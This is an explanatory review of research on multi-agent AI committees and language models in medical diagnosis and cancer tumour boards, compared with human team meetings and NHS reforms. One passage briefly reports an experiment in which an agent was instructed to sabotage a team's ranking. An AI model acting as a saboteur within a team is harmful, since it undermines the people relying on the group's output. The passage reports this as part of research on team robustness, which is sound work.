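The mixed team came first on every measure, but some of its leads were tiny. On the 165 complex case reports, it got one more case right than the best team of copies. On the 498 rare disease cases, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in fewer than ten more cases than Gemini alone. Its lead was more convincing for how often the correct diagnosis appeared in the top ten, which suggests that mixing models helps mainly by widening the range of possible diagnoses.

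The same model, o4-mini, supervised every team and graded the answers, so Yuan and colleagues checked whether this had produced the mixed team's lead. On 40 of the cases, the mixed team's first diagnoses were still the best with Gemini or Claude as supervisor. They were also the best across all the rare disease cases when a separate program graded the answers by matching them to standard disease names.

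On the complex case reports, Gemini scored 20.0% alone and 33.9% as a team of three copies, but that team's supervisor was o4-mini, which scored 32.1% alone, so much of the apparent gain may have come from o4-mini. Unlike Zöller and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues did not pool the three models' separate lists without a conversation. Their results therefore support mixing models but don't show that discussion is necessary.

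### Holding back the best member

A mixed team usually has stronger and weaker members, and Kurvers and colleagues' result predicts that the weaker ones can lower the team's performance. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with teams of four different models that discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their experts. The "expert" in that comparison is whichever model is right on each question. The gap is much smaller when the teams are compared with the best single model, which is a fairer test.

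| Percentage correct | Best single model | Team | Team told who knows most | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

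Each test had just 100 questions, so the team was clearly worse than its best member only in mathematics. But it was never better, and it used several times as much computing. When the researchers told the team which member knew most about each question, it beat the best single model on four of the five tests. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify that member.

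A separate set of tests gave stronger evidence of dilution. Teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent received an expert's explanation of what each item was worth. The team's ranking error was 79% higher than that agent's alone. Telling the team which agent was the expert did not help, and the error was still 82% higher than the expert's. Larger teams fell further short of their expert. In the transcripts, the gap tended to be wider when the other agents proposed compromises, such as moving an item halfway towards the expert's position, and narrower when they deferred to the expert. The teams ran on two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

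Pappu and colleagues cite experiments in which human groups matched their expert's performance once they knew who the expert was. If that also applies to hospital teams, a team that recognises its best radiologist may use that knowledge better than these agents did. One advantage of compromise was that an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

### Where hospital research is a poor guide

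The condition that members be about equally accurate should also apply to machines, because it follows from how votes are counted. The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over. Two radiologists may have trained at different hospitals and seen thousands of different patients, so they notice different things in the same scan. A surgeon and an oncologist have even less training in common. These differences make their errors less alike, whereas copies of one model have the same training even when their role prompts differ. Specialists also have separate sources of information, but agents that read the same case summary all lack the information it leaves out, even if different companies built their models.

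*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covers 38 expert roles and 1,140 questions. The role prompts had little effect on the overall quality of replies, but made them more structured, more professional in tone and harder to read. They worked best in advisory fields such as medicine, partly because that style suits advice. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that telling Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, to answer as a practising physician lowered its score on medical licensing questions from 48.0% to 26.5%.

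Instructions about how to reason may not create independent errors either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that telling some copies of a model to start with small cases and others to work backwards did not improve their vote in a mathematics competition. Kohli found that asking the nine models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Some evidence favors role prompts. In the MedAgents tests, six agents given different specialties outscored six given the same one, and roles raised the professional medicine scores in Choi and colleagues' experiment. A role may prompt a model to use knowledge it would otherwise leave out, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

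### When a panel is worth having

Some panels outperform their best member even when the members' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts checked product descriptions for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single member. Errors were more alike within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Zöller and colleagues' study, the five models together also included the correct diagnosis in their top five more often than the best model did alone.

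Other panels did little better than their best member, or did worse. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Differences in the models' ability probably explain part of that shortfall. Shared errors probably explain another part, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best one, but that a varied group beat repeated answers from one model when its members were of similar quality. Kurvers and colleagues found the same condition for doctors.

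Most of these comparisons identify the best model only after marking the models' answers. A hospital without marked cases of its own doesn't know which model is best, and a panel protects it from relying on a poor one. Testing the models on a few hundred past cases with known outcomes would show which is best, how often they fail on the same cases, and whether a vote does better than the best one.

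A panel's disagreements may also be more useful than its majority answer. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. A hospital could use disagreement to choose which cases its doctors should examine more closely. It could not safely skip the others, because about one in eleven unanimous answers was still wrong, a rate that would be almost impossible if the models made their mistakes independently.

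## AI systems at real tumour boards

Most of the AI committees described so far answered exam questions or worked on published case reports. Researchers have also tested language models on cases from real tumour boards. In some studies, the model recommends a treatment and the researchers compare its advice with the board's. In others, the model summarises the patient's record and the specialists still make the decision.

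### Matching the board's decision

*Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLMs in Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making for Challenging Cancer Cases* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared single-agent and multi-agent designs on data from real MDT meetings, using each team's consensus as the reference. In the designs that came closest to the teams' decisions, the agents had specialist roles and could talk to one another.

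This is direct evidence for copying the hospital format, but a conversation between agents also uses far more computing than a single reply. *TumorBoard* (2026), which describes a committee for brain tumour cases, sets a stricter test. It counts an improvement as the committee's only if the improvement remains when every version has the same base model, documents, case information and total computing.

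Stifini and colleagues found no clear advantage for deliberation in their hundred gastrointestinal cases. GPT-5 matched the board in 83 cases when a single prompt told it to simulate a whole board, and in 82 when told to reason as several experts in turn. As a single specialist, it matched the board in 78 to 84 cases, depending on the specialty. A majority vote of the three specialist answers matched in 87. All these differences could be due to chance. Stifini and colleagues conclude that the methods perform alike, but by their own calculation, 14 of the 15 comparisons had at most a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, so they could easily have missed a modest advantage. They also had one model write the whole deliberation in a single reply, whereas the agents in the other study exchanged messages.

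The vote differed from the board's decision in 13 cases, and in 11 of those, none of the three roles had chosen the board's treatment. We would expect this if the roles share the base model's errors, but also if the board was wrong.

*Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, in ESMO Daily Reporter, summarises a prospective, blinded test run by a hospital in Hyderabad, India. The hospital's board and ChatGPT considered the same 106 patients in parallel, with cancers at 21 sites in the body. The investigators scored agreement on the main question in each case as 2 (full), 1 (partial) or 0 (none). The average was 1.42, or 71% of the maximum.

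| Agreement on the main question | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 58 | 54.7% |
| Partial | 35 | 33.0% |
| None | 13 | 12.3% |

Agreement was highest on whether to aim for a cure or symptom relief (1.74), followed by radiotherapy (1.68) and surgery (1.55). It was lowest on drug treatment (1.40) and further tests (1.39), where there are usually more options.

The study also assessed which advice was better when the two partly agreed. ChatGPT's was preferable in 19.8% of all cases and the board's in 13.2%, or 21 and 14 of the 35 patients with partial agreement. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in ten. The result also matters only if the judges were independent of the board. Some answers came from GPT-4 and others from GPT-5, a much stronger model, so the averages describe neither model well.

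### Why agreement is a poor yardstick

Concordance is the share of cases in which an AI system recommends what the human board recommended. A board can be wrong, and the evidence that boards improve care is weak, although *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, a systematic review, calls the board's decision the "gold standard".

Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment, and the board chooses it for 85 of them. An AI system that always chooses the best treatment will agree with the board in 85 cases. So will a system that repeats all 15 of the board's mistakes and adds 15 of its own, although it is right in only 70 cases. A system that copies every decision the board makes will agree with it in all 100 cases, including the 15 mistakes.

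There is often no single best treatment. Mrs Hale's team planned to offer her surgery or focused radiotherapy if her lymph node was clear. If the team had written down only surgery, an AI system that recommended radiotherapy would have scored zero for a treatment the team considered acceptable.

Agreement is also easy when a patient's stage leaves little to decide. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* compares a model with the pancreatic cancer team at a hospital in Leshan, China. The two chose the same broad category of treatment for 119 of 125 patients (95.2%). They agreed on all 22 patients whose cancer had spread to other organs. Surgery is rarely an option for such patients, so a simple rule would have done nearly as well. Among the 36 patients whose tumours surgeons could remove, they agreed on 32. The study covered fewer than half of the 269 patients the team discussed.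 If the others had incomplete records or complicated illnesses, the included patients were easier cases than the team usually sees.

How a study defines agreement can change the result as much as the system does. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reviews studies of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that predates current language models. In one study of stomach cancer, its rate of agreement with doctors was 41.5% under a strict definition and 87.5% under a looser one.

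Concordance also depends on the hospital. In lung cancer, Watson's concordance with tumour boards ranged from 65.8% in one study to 92.4% in another. Differences between patients may explain some of this gap, but boards also have different drugs, budgets and guidelines. According to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, cost was the main reason for disagreement in a Chinese study. Recommending a drug the patient can't afford is unhelpful, but it may not be a medical error.

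Concordance is still useful for finding cases to examine. If a system disagrees with the board on 15 patients, its developer can ask independent specialists to review those cases. Some cases where the system and the board agree also need checking, because both may have made the same mistake.

### A hundred lung cancer cases, graded by outsiders

In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026) took 100 cases from the lung cancer team at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia and had outside specialists grade both the team and an AI. The team had decided 50 of the cases before it knew about the study, and the other 50 after learning that researchers would compare its decisions with an AI's.

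The researchers tested GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek model separately, not as a committee. They gave each model the documents prepared for each meeting, without patients' names or the team's conclusion. The documents included the medical history and the written scan and pathology reports, sometimes incomplete or out of order. The researchers told each model to act as an oncologist, follow published guidelines, and recommend treatment and further scans and laboratory tests. Each model answered once per case. GPT-5 cost less than one US cent per case, while a discussion in the Swedish study of tumour boards cost about €212, but the models' answers also relied on reports that the hospital's specialists had written.

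Two lung oncologists from other hospitals then graded everything from 1 to 5, without labels showing who had written what. They graded separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

| Average grade | Team unaware of the study | Team aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Team, overall | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5, average of three areas | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5, treatment only | 4.82 | 4.46 |
| DeepSeek, average of three areas | 4.56 | 4.54 |
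| DeepSeek, treatment only | 4.18 | 4.20 |

GPT-5's average grade was clearly above the team's grade in both halves of the study, but the two aren't directly comparable. The graders gave the team one overall grade, whereas each model's grade is the average of three, two of which concern further tests. Recommending a sensible scan is easier than choosing a treatment, and both models got their lowest grades for treatment. In the second half, GPT-5's treatment grade was only 0.12 points above the team's overall grade, and DeepSeek's was slightly below it.

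The graders also disagreed about the team, which shows how much grades of this kind depend on who gives them. Before their discussion, one gave the team's decisions an average of 4.26 and the other 3.30, a larger gap than GPT-5's lead in either half. They gave the same grade in only 31% of cases, and their agreement was not far above chance (kappa 0.17). The final grades average 4.24, so the discussions mostly ended near the higher grade. This probably didn't exaggerate GPT-5's lead, because lower grades for the team would have widened it.

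Removing the labels may not have hidden which conclusions came from GPT-5 and which from the team. GPT-5 wrote about 1,400 tokens per case under fixed headings, and a busy team is unlikely to have written its conclusion that way. Viculin and colleagues acknowledge that a response resembling a full checklist may score well on such scales. A fairer test would put the team's decision and the model's into the same short format and grade both on the same three areas.

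High average scores can also hide dangerous advice. The researchers examined every case in which a model scored 2 or less for treatment or usefulness, three for GPT-5 and 16 for DeepSeek. In one, the model recommended an immunotherapy drug for a patient with a bulging aorta and a blood clot, without mentioning the risk to the blood vessels. In several others, the models recommended aggressive treatment before anyone had confirmed whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. For Mrs Hale, that would mean planning chemotherapy and radiotherapy because of a slightly enlarged node that might be harmless. The study doesn't give a matching count of the team's worst decisions, so it can't show whether the models or the team were safer.

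In the second half of the study, the models tended to do better on cases where the team had done worse (a correlation of −0.38). If that pattern is real, a model could be useful as a second opinion even if it were no better than the team on average. But the pattern did not appear in the first half, and it was one of many comparisons.

Expert grading solves two of the problems with concordance. Graders can accept either of two reasonable treatments, and they can prefer the AI's advice to the board's. But they still judge the advice using the same documents and guidelines, without knowing how the patient fared. If the documents omit what the patient wants, as they often do, graders may give full marks to a plan that the patient will refuse.

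Specialists at a meeting question one another as well as giving advice. This study didn't test that questioning, because each model answered only once per case.

### Stanford's automated summaries

AI that prepares cases needs less trust than AI that recommends treatment, and hospitals have started using it sooner. *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*, by Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues, describes one such system at Stanford's board for chest cancers. The board's members look at each patient's scans and pathology during the meeting, with a short case summary on display.

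The first version used a language model, but staff still had to do much of the work by hand for every patient, which was hard to sustain. *VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026) puts the normal preparation time at 15 to 30 minutes per case for each clinician, and Microsoft reports that Stanford's tumour boards see 4,000 patients a year. If every case took that long, preparation would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours a year with only one clinician per case.

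Ellis-Caleo and colleagues therefore built and compared several automated methods. Physicians wrote reference summaries, and the researchers scored the automated ones with lists of facts. For Mrs Hale, the list might include the tumour's size, the enlarged lymph node and her poor lung function. A summary would lose marks for leaving out her lung function, however well written it was, but not for wording the facts differently from the physician. The researchers also tested whether a language model could do the scoring, which would make it practical to check far more summaries than physicians have time to read.

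The chosen method went into routine use at the board, and the developers continued to monitor it. It is one of the few systems here to have influenced real meetings. The monitoring can show whether the summaries stay accurate, but a hospital would need a different study to learn whether they lead to better treatment.

One limitation of the Stanford summaries is that they draw on a fixed window of recent notes. If a patient reacted badly to a drug eight years ago and no recent note mentions it, the model never reads about it. Kiiskinen and colleagues built VISTA Architect, also at Stanford, to work from the longer record. It does this in three steps:

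1. A program turns the record into a network of linked entries, without using a language model. The median patient had 3,608 entries.
2. A language model reads the network in small pieces and combines repeated mentions of the same event. If six notes mention one operation, the timeline shows it once, on the day it happened, with links to the notes.
3. The system groups the events into phases, such as diagnosis or a first course of treatment, and stores a summary of the patient's current state.

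The researchers checked 15 items for each of 1,180 patients, and 17,063 of the 17,700 answers were correct (96.4%). A tumour board needs every item for a patient to be correct. If errors were spread evenly and independently, about 42% of patients would have at least one (1 − 0.964¹⁵). The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the patients with the most confusing records. Some items are easy, such as date of birth and sex, and others are harder, such as side effects of treatment. None of the 15 covers what the patient wants or who lives with them.

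### Counting the facts in a summary

Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator looks more like an AI committee. A coordinating agent calls on others that handle the patient's history, scans, pathology, cancer stage or clinical trials, and doctors can question the agents in the Microsoft Teams chat where they discuss the case. *Demo* (Blondeel, Preston and colleagues, 2025) tested only the agent that writes the patient's history, so its results do not show whether the agents work well together.

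The agent's summaries were scored with TBFact, which uses a language model to compare each one with a doctor's summary. TBFact splits both summaries into short factual claims and rates each claim's importance. It then checks whether the other summary supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, with half a mark for partial support. Recall is the share of the doctor's facts that the agent included. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that also appear in the doctor's summary.

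The test used 71 cancer patients whose cases a board had discussed.

| Importance | Facts in doctors' summaries | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 816 | 84% | 62% |
| Medium | 517 | 64% | 29% |
| Low | 240 | 42% | 20% |
| All | 1,573 | 71% | 45% |

Recall depended heavily on the prompt. With a generic prompt, it was only 56% overall and 66% for the most important facts. The better prompt had instructions for the agent to put events in order and focus on what these boards usually need, such as genetic test results and responses to earlier treatment.

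The agent's precision was 45% mainly because it wrote too much. It gave about 61 facts per patient, compared with about 22 in the doctors' summaries. The patients' notes supported 96.3% of the agent's facts, and most of the rest were reasonable inferences from several notes, such as that a patient had had more than one operation. The English teams that Soukup and colleagues filmed spent less than three minutes on an average case, which would leave little time to take in and discuss 61 facts.

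Blondeel and colleagues report that the agent captured at least part of 94% of the most important facts. It missed the other 6% entirely, which is about 49 facts, or roughly two for every three patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on which facts it missed, since a missing allergy can matter more than several missing scan dates.

The recall figures also leave out a quarter of what the doctors said. The researchers removed any fact from the board's discussion that they couldn't find in the records, such as a patient's tiredness during chemotherapy, because no agent could have retrieved it. Some of these facts were missing only because the researchers had removed notes to protect patients' privacy, but others may never have been recorded. If all of them counted as omissions, overall recall would fall from 71% to about 53%. Although 71% is a fair measure of the agent's performance, the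 share of relevant facts available to a board that relied on the summary alone would be closer to 53%.

TBFact's importance ratings also need careful interpretation, because a language model assigned them and they exactly matched medically trained reviewers' ratings in 60% of cases. The ratings are higher for facts such as tumour stage and genetic results. A note that Mrs Hale looks after her husband might well be rated low, and the agent included fewer than half of the low-importance facts. The overall scores were more reliable, correlating at about 0.7 with experts' assessments.

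Doctors at the Mayo Clinic have since tried the system on past cases of breast, liver and brain cancer. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* reports 57 survey responses from five physicians, with average scores above 2.8 out of 4 on every question. Reviewing a summary took trainee specialists about 14 minutes less per patient than writing one, though some already knew the cases, which may have made reviewing faster. The reviewers found the summaries too long, with gaps in some specialties and unreliable links to sources. The evaluation does not show that the system is safe enough for routine care.

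### When the summary leaves something out

Members of a tumour board can spot a false statement in a summary more easily than an omission. If Mrs Hale's summary put her tumour in the left lung, the radiologist would see the mistake as soon as the scan came up. If it left out her breathing tests, the members would see a small tumour in a woman who seemed fit for surgery, and nothing on the screen would suggest that the tests were missing.

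The chest physician might still remember the tests and mention them. But the omission would have created a hidden profile, and groups given hidden profiles in experiments often chose wrongly. If the physician were away that week, the team would have no safeguard against the omission.

Doctors' own summaries also leave things out, so it is fairer to compare the agent's summary with what a tired trainee would have written the night before. The agent may do better on facts buried in old notes. TBFact can't detect such an advantage because it uses the doctor's summary as the reference, so anything extra lowers the agent's score, even an important fact that the doctor missed.

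But a doctor who writes a summary has read the record, and can often answer a question about something the summary leaves out. That may partly explain why the Amsterdam teams did better when the treating doctor presented the case. If software writes the summary and a doctor only skims it, there may be nobody at the meeting who has read the full record. The time saved in the Mayo evaluation came from reviewing summaries instead of writing them. A reviewer can check each statement by following its link to the source, but to find an omission, they have to go back to the record, which takes much of the time the system was supposed to save.

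Researchers could measure the danger directly by taking past cases in which one fact decided the treatment, removing that fact from half of the summaries, and having specialists discuss the cases in simulated meetings. They would learn more about the risk by counting how many teams asked for the missing fact, and how many chose a different treatment without it, than by calculating a recall score. The same experiment would work with an AI committee, which is likely to be more vulnerable because none of its agents has met the patient.

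Letting members or agents query the record during the discussion would help with some omissions, as long as somebody thought to ask. Asking about Mrs Hale's fitness for surgery would bring up her breathing tests, but no query would find anything the nurse had heard about her husband and never written down.

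## Reforms of the meetings and their machine equivalents

England has been trying to reform its cancer team meetings for almost a decade. Cancer Research UK's *Improving the effectiveness of multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer services* summarises research that the charity published in 2017. The researchers observed 624 case discussions and surveyed team members twice, receiving about 2,300 and 1,250 replies. Around half of the patients were discussed for two minutes or less, which was too little time for complicated cases.

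The official response was NHS England's *Streamlining Multi-Disciplinary Team Meetings* (2020). Under this guidance, every cancer patient stays on the meeting's list, but the team need not discuss those whose treatment is already clear. Specialists in each region agree on "standards of care", the points in treatment where a recognised guideline sets out what to offer. Before the meeting, a consultant or a small triage group decides which patients fit one of these standards. Hospitals need not adopt this system, but those that do must follow the guidance.

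Five years later, few staff said their meetings fully followed the guidance. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,455 staff in mid-2025. Only 46% of those who answered the question had heard of the guidance, and 13% of that group, or about 6% of respondents, said their meetings followed it in full. The true figure may be lower, because people who volunteer for such a survey are probably more interested in the meetings than their colleagues. Breast cancer teams typically discussed 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or one and a half to three minutes each.

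The UK government's *The National Cancer Plan for England*, published in February 2026, acknowledges reports that the meetings have become "unwieldy and rigid". The government asked the Royal College of Radiologists to review them by the summer and promised new guidance in spring 2027. The college had already joined other professional societies in calling for a "radical overhaul", partly because of staff shortages (Royal College of Radiologists). Clinicians and policy experts who met for The King's Fund's *Delivering the National Cancer Plan* also thought discussing every case had become unsustainable. But the plan also calls for specialist teams to review more patients' treatment. In August, *Can the National Cancer Plan deliver faster care and better outcomes?* (Sample, 2026) noted that a new government was now responsible for carrying out the plan.

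### What an expert panel agreed

After studying the twelve London teams, Raine and colleagues drew up 68 possible improvements. Sixteen people, including clinicians, policy-makers and three patient representatives, rated each improvement from 1 to 9, met to discuss their differences, and then rated each one again. They strongly agreed on 21. The table compares these with the 2020 guidance on five remedies.

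| Remedy | Panel (2014) | NHS England (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases by difficulty | Discuss every new patient, even if a clear protocol exists | List routine patients but don't discuss them |
| Required facts | Each team agrees what to present; other illnesses and medical history always included | Ten items for patients the team won't discuss |
| Trained chair | Train every chair | No training requirement |
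| Recorded disagreement | Not among the 21 | Not mentioned |
| Audit | Check yearly whether staff carried out decisions | Review a sample of cases every three months |

The panel's agreement shows what experienced people believed would work. No team had tested the 21 recommendations as a package, and Raine and colleagues called for a randomised trial of a meeting that adopted them.

### Sorting cases by difficulty

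The panel and NHS England disagree most clearly about sorting patients for discussion. Even within the panel, one oncologist called discussing every patient a safety net, while another saw little point in going through an established protocol again.

The guidance describes two pilots. At Barts Health in London, a coordinator, a radiologist, an oncologist, a surgeon and a nurse met for about an hour to triage patients two days before the breast cancer meeting. The average list fell from 89 patients to 57. Some of the patients taken off the list had incomplete results, so the team may only have postponed their discussions. A radiologist said the change generally saved an hour of preparation, but the triage group used about five hours of staff time a week. At Southport and Ormskirk, staff expected to sort out about 15% of urology cases beforehand, which would free ten minutes of a 90-minute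 meeting. One person in the college's survey thought 80% of cases could follow standard pathways.

These pilots counted patients and minutes, so they don't show whether the undiscussed patients received the right treatment or whether the others benefited from the extra time. Some indirect evidence suggests that time matters. Schweiger and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which surgeons at busy centres contributed less to discussions of ovarian cancer, and fewer patients had surgery. But busy centres may also differ from quiet ones in their patients or operating capacity.

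Mrs Hale could not skip the discussion at first, because the guidance requires all relevant test results and nobody has sampled her lymph node. If the node turns out to be clear, a triage doctor might see a small tumour and a guideline that recommends surgery. Any doubt, including one about her home life, should send her case to the full meeting. But the triage doctor would have that doubt only after learning about her breathing tests or her husband. Sorting therefore depends on some of the facts that discussions often miss.

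Kim and colleagues built sorting into MDAgents, which sends simple questions to one agent and harder ones to a team. On text questions, it was right about 81% of the time, compared with 64% to 72% for versions that sent every question down the same route. The higher accuracy suggests that sorting does more than save computing, because some questions suit a single agent and others suit a group. All the MDAgents tests used benchmark questions, not patients whose records might be incomplete.

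The audit by Zhu and colleagues gives a reason for caution about letting models sort questions by difficulty. MDAgents classed about 1,900 of the 2,400 questions (79%) as basic and sent the rest to teams. The same models answering alone got 26% of the questions wrong. Even if they would have missed every question that went to a team, about 5% of the questions must have been both classed as basic and too hard for a single agent. The true share was probably higher, because a model that misunderstands a question may also misjudge its difficulty.

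Some of the same researchers later built *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), which passes health questions up through tiers modelled on a nurse, a physician and a supervisor. Removing the lowest tier lowered its safety scores the most. An early mistake matters more in such a system because a case that the first tier wrongly clears may never reach the others.

A developer could instead collect separate answers from different models and start a discussion only when they disagree. This avoids asking a model to judge how difficult it finds a question, but it misses errors that all the models share. About one in eleven unanimous answers in Kohli's panel was wrong.

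Whatever sorting method the developer uses, it can copy a check from the English guidance, under which teams re-examine a sample of cases and ask whether sorting them differently would have changed the treatment. This check requires more meetings at a hospital, but a developer can run it by sending a random tenth of the "basic" cases to the full committee and counting how many answers improve and how many get worse.

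### A required set of facts

Missing information was one of the most common complaints in the college's survey. About 44% of staff said referral forms often lacked detail, 40% said pathology results were often unavailable, and 44% complained of repeated discussions of the same patients. A fixed list of facts might prevent some of these problems. Researchers have tried one in a working cancer meeting and scored the discussions before and after its introduction.

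The list they used, MDT-QuIC, has tick boxes for the points a discussion should cover, including the patient's personal circumstances. *Quality and efficacy of Multidisciplinary Team (MDT) quality assessment tools* (Brown, Bekker and Young, 2022) describes what happened when the checklist's designers introduced it to a urology team, along with team training and written guidance.

| | Before | After |
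|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the team reached a decision | 82.2% | 92.7% |
| Score for information presented | 29.6% | 38.4% |
| Score for teamwork | 32.9% | 41.7% |

Meetings also became eight minutes shorter, and the average case took 16 seconds less. Undecided cases fell from about 18% to about 7%, which would save many patients from waiting for another meeting. A team with fuller information would plausibly reach more decisions.

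However, the study had no comparison team, and the checklist was introduced with two other changes, so its own effect is unknown. The study also didn't test whether the decisions were right. A team could reach more decisions because it collected better information or because it felt more pressure to finish. The higher information scores favour the first explanation, but observers gave those scores using MDT-MODe, which the checklist's designers also developed. Brown and colleagues found 18 studies of seven paper-based tools, and one London research group had carried out 15 of those studies. Only the urology study used a tool to change how a team worked. The others mostly examined whether the tools measured meetings consistently.

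NHS England's ten required items include the stage of the cancer, the patient's fitness, other illnesses and suitability for clinical trials. They also include the patient's preference, but only "if known", so a team could satisfy the rule for Mrs Hale without asking her. Raine's panel rejected a stricter rule that would have required treatment preferences before every discussion. One doctor argued that asking makes little sense before the team knows the diagnosis. That objection is fair for treatment preferences, but a nurse can ask who depends on the patient at home before the biopsy has been read. The National Cancer Plan promises each patient an assessment at diagnosis that covers social needs, which could supply this information if somebody passes it to the meeting.

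An AI committee can enforce the rule more strictly. The program can require an entry in every field before it starts, and it can record "we asked and she had no preference" separately from "nobody asked". Each entry could link to the note it came from, so that a model can't fill a gap with a guess. This takes almost no effort, but it only helps with facts the developer thought to include, and somebody still has to ask Mrs Hale what she prefers.

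No published experiment seems to have tested required fields in a medical AI committee. The hidden profile experiments support the general idea, because agents did much better when the program made them disclose facts before deciding. But Basu's results suggest that completing a field may not be enough, since models acknowledged patients' wishes yet often barely changed their recommendations. A useful test would compare recommendations when the field is empty, when it contains an unimportant fact, and when it contains one that should change the plan.

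### Trained chairs and orchestrating agents

A good chair can ask for missing facts, bring in a quiet nurse and end a repetitive discussion. *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, a review of 74 articles, recommends a qualified chair. Observers can rate chairs with a tool called ATLAS, and Brown and colleagues judged its scores reliable. None of this shows that training a chair improves decisions. The closest evidence comes from the urology study, in which the team received training while the checklist was being introduced.

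MDT-FIT takes a broader approach, in which team members assess their own meeting online, an outsider observes it, and a facilitator then leads a discussion of the anonymous results. A nurse who would not criticise a surgeon in person might do so anonymously. Brown and colleagues reviewed only paper tools, so they didn't cover MDT-FIT. According to Schweiger and colleagues, assessment tools have improved how teams function, but the link between a team's performance and its patients' treatment is still poorly understood. The case for MDT-FIT therefore rests on better teamwork, without evidence that patients do better.

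In an AI committee, an orchestrating agent does much of the chair's work by deciding which agent to call, what to ask and when to stop. Researchers can test its contribution by removing it, and Kim and colleagues did something close to this with MDAgents. The committee averaged 71.8% without a moderator's review or outside medical documents, 77.6% with the review, and 80.3% with both. This is more direct evidence than hospitals have for their chairs, although part of the gain could come from the extra computing rather than from chairing.

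The controller that Babu and colleagues tested on hidden profiles gives a clearer idea of what a chair should do. It called on quiet agents and asked for facts that nobody had mentioned. Many human chairs already try to do this, but a program can do it on every case without tiring or giving its own specialty's opinion.

An orchestrator can also do harm. In Bai and colleagues' simulated department, changing the prompts for the chair and deputy greatly changed how often the committee recommended immediate surgery. A hospital would need years to notice that a human chair had that much influence, because each chair sees different patients, but a developer can find it in a day by replaying the same cases with several versions of the prompt. This test is the closest thing an orchestrator has to training, and the developer should repeat it whenever the base model changes.

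### Keeping disagreement on the record

Of the five remedies, recording disagreement has the weakest evidence from human teams. Schweiger and colleagues cite a 2013 study that described it as necessary for open teamwork. Neither the panel's final list nor the NHS guidance includes it, and no study appears to have tested whether it changes treatment. It is still a reasonable remedy, because if the surgeon and the oncologist disagreed about Mrs Hale, her consultant should know before presenting one plan as the obvious choice. The record would also show the consultant which specialist to call if her breathing got worse.

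Recording disagreement would also give a busy team more to write, and members might object less freely if their names went into the record. A patient who reads that the specialists disagreed could lose confidence in a sound plan, or could correctly understand that she has a choice.

AI committees avoid the first two problems, because the program saves every message and an agent has no reputation to protect. But most designs discard the disagreement. In AI Consilium, most first drafts met at least one objection, yet nearly every consultation ended in agreement. A doctor who sees only the final vote would think nearly every case had been easy. The committee's report could print each agent's first answer, its main reason and any later change.

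A developer should show only disagreements that arose without an instruction to object, since an assigned dissenter's objection is little evidence about the case. Even uninstructed disagreement may reflect random variation if all the agents run on one model. Kohli's panel of different models was right much less often when its members were split, which gives some support for showing disagreement. It is a useful warning to the doctor, though it doesn't indicate which side is right.

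Researchers have not yet tested whether doctors use such a warning well. They could show doctors the same recommendations with and without the minority view, including some cases where the committee is right and some where it is wrong. If doctors caught more of the committee's errors but also abandoned many of its correct recommendations, the record would need a better format.

### Finding out what happened afterwards

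Raine's panel wanted teams to record who would carry out each decision and the reason for any change of plan, and to check yearly whether their decisions had gone ahead. The NHS guidance adds a comparison between patients who were discussed and those who were not. These measures address the patchy records that Raine and colleagues found in some London teams.

Audit has been tested outside team meetings, and more thoroughly than the other remedies have been tested within them. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers and colleagues, 2012), a review of 140 randomised trials across healthcare, found that telling professionals how they were performing typically raised their use of the recommended practice by 4.3 percentage points, a small but useful gain. But the gain is in what professionals do, and a cancer team that carries out more of its decisions helps patients only if the decisions are good. Glasgow's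 better survival doesn't establish that audit helps patients, because audit was only one of several reforms there.

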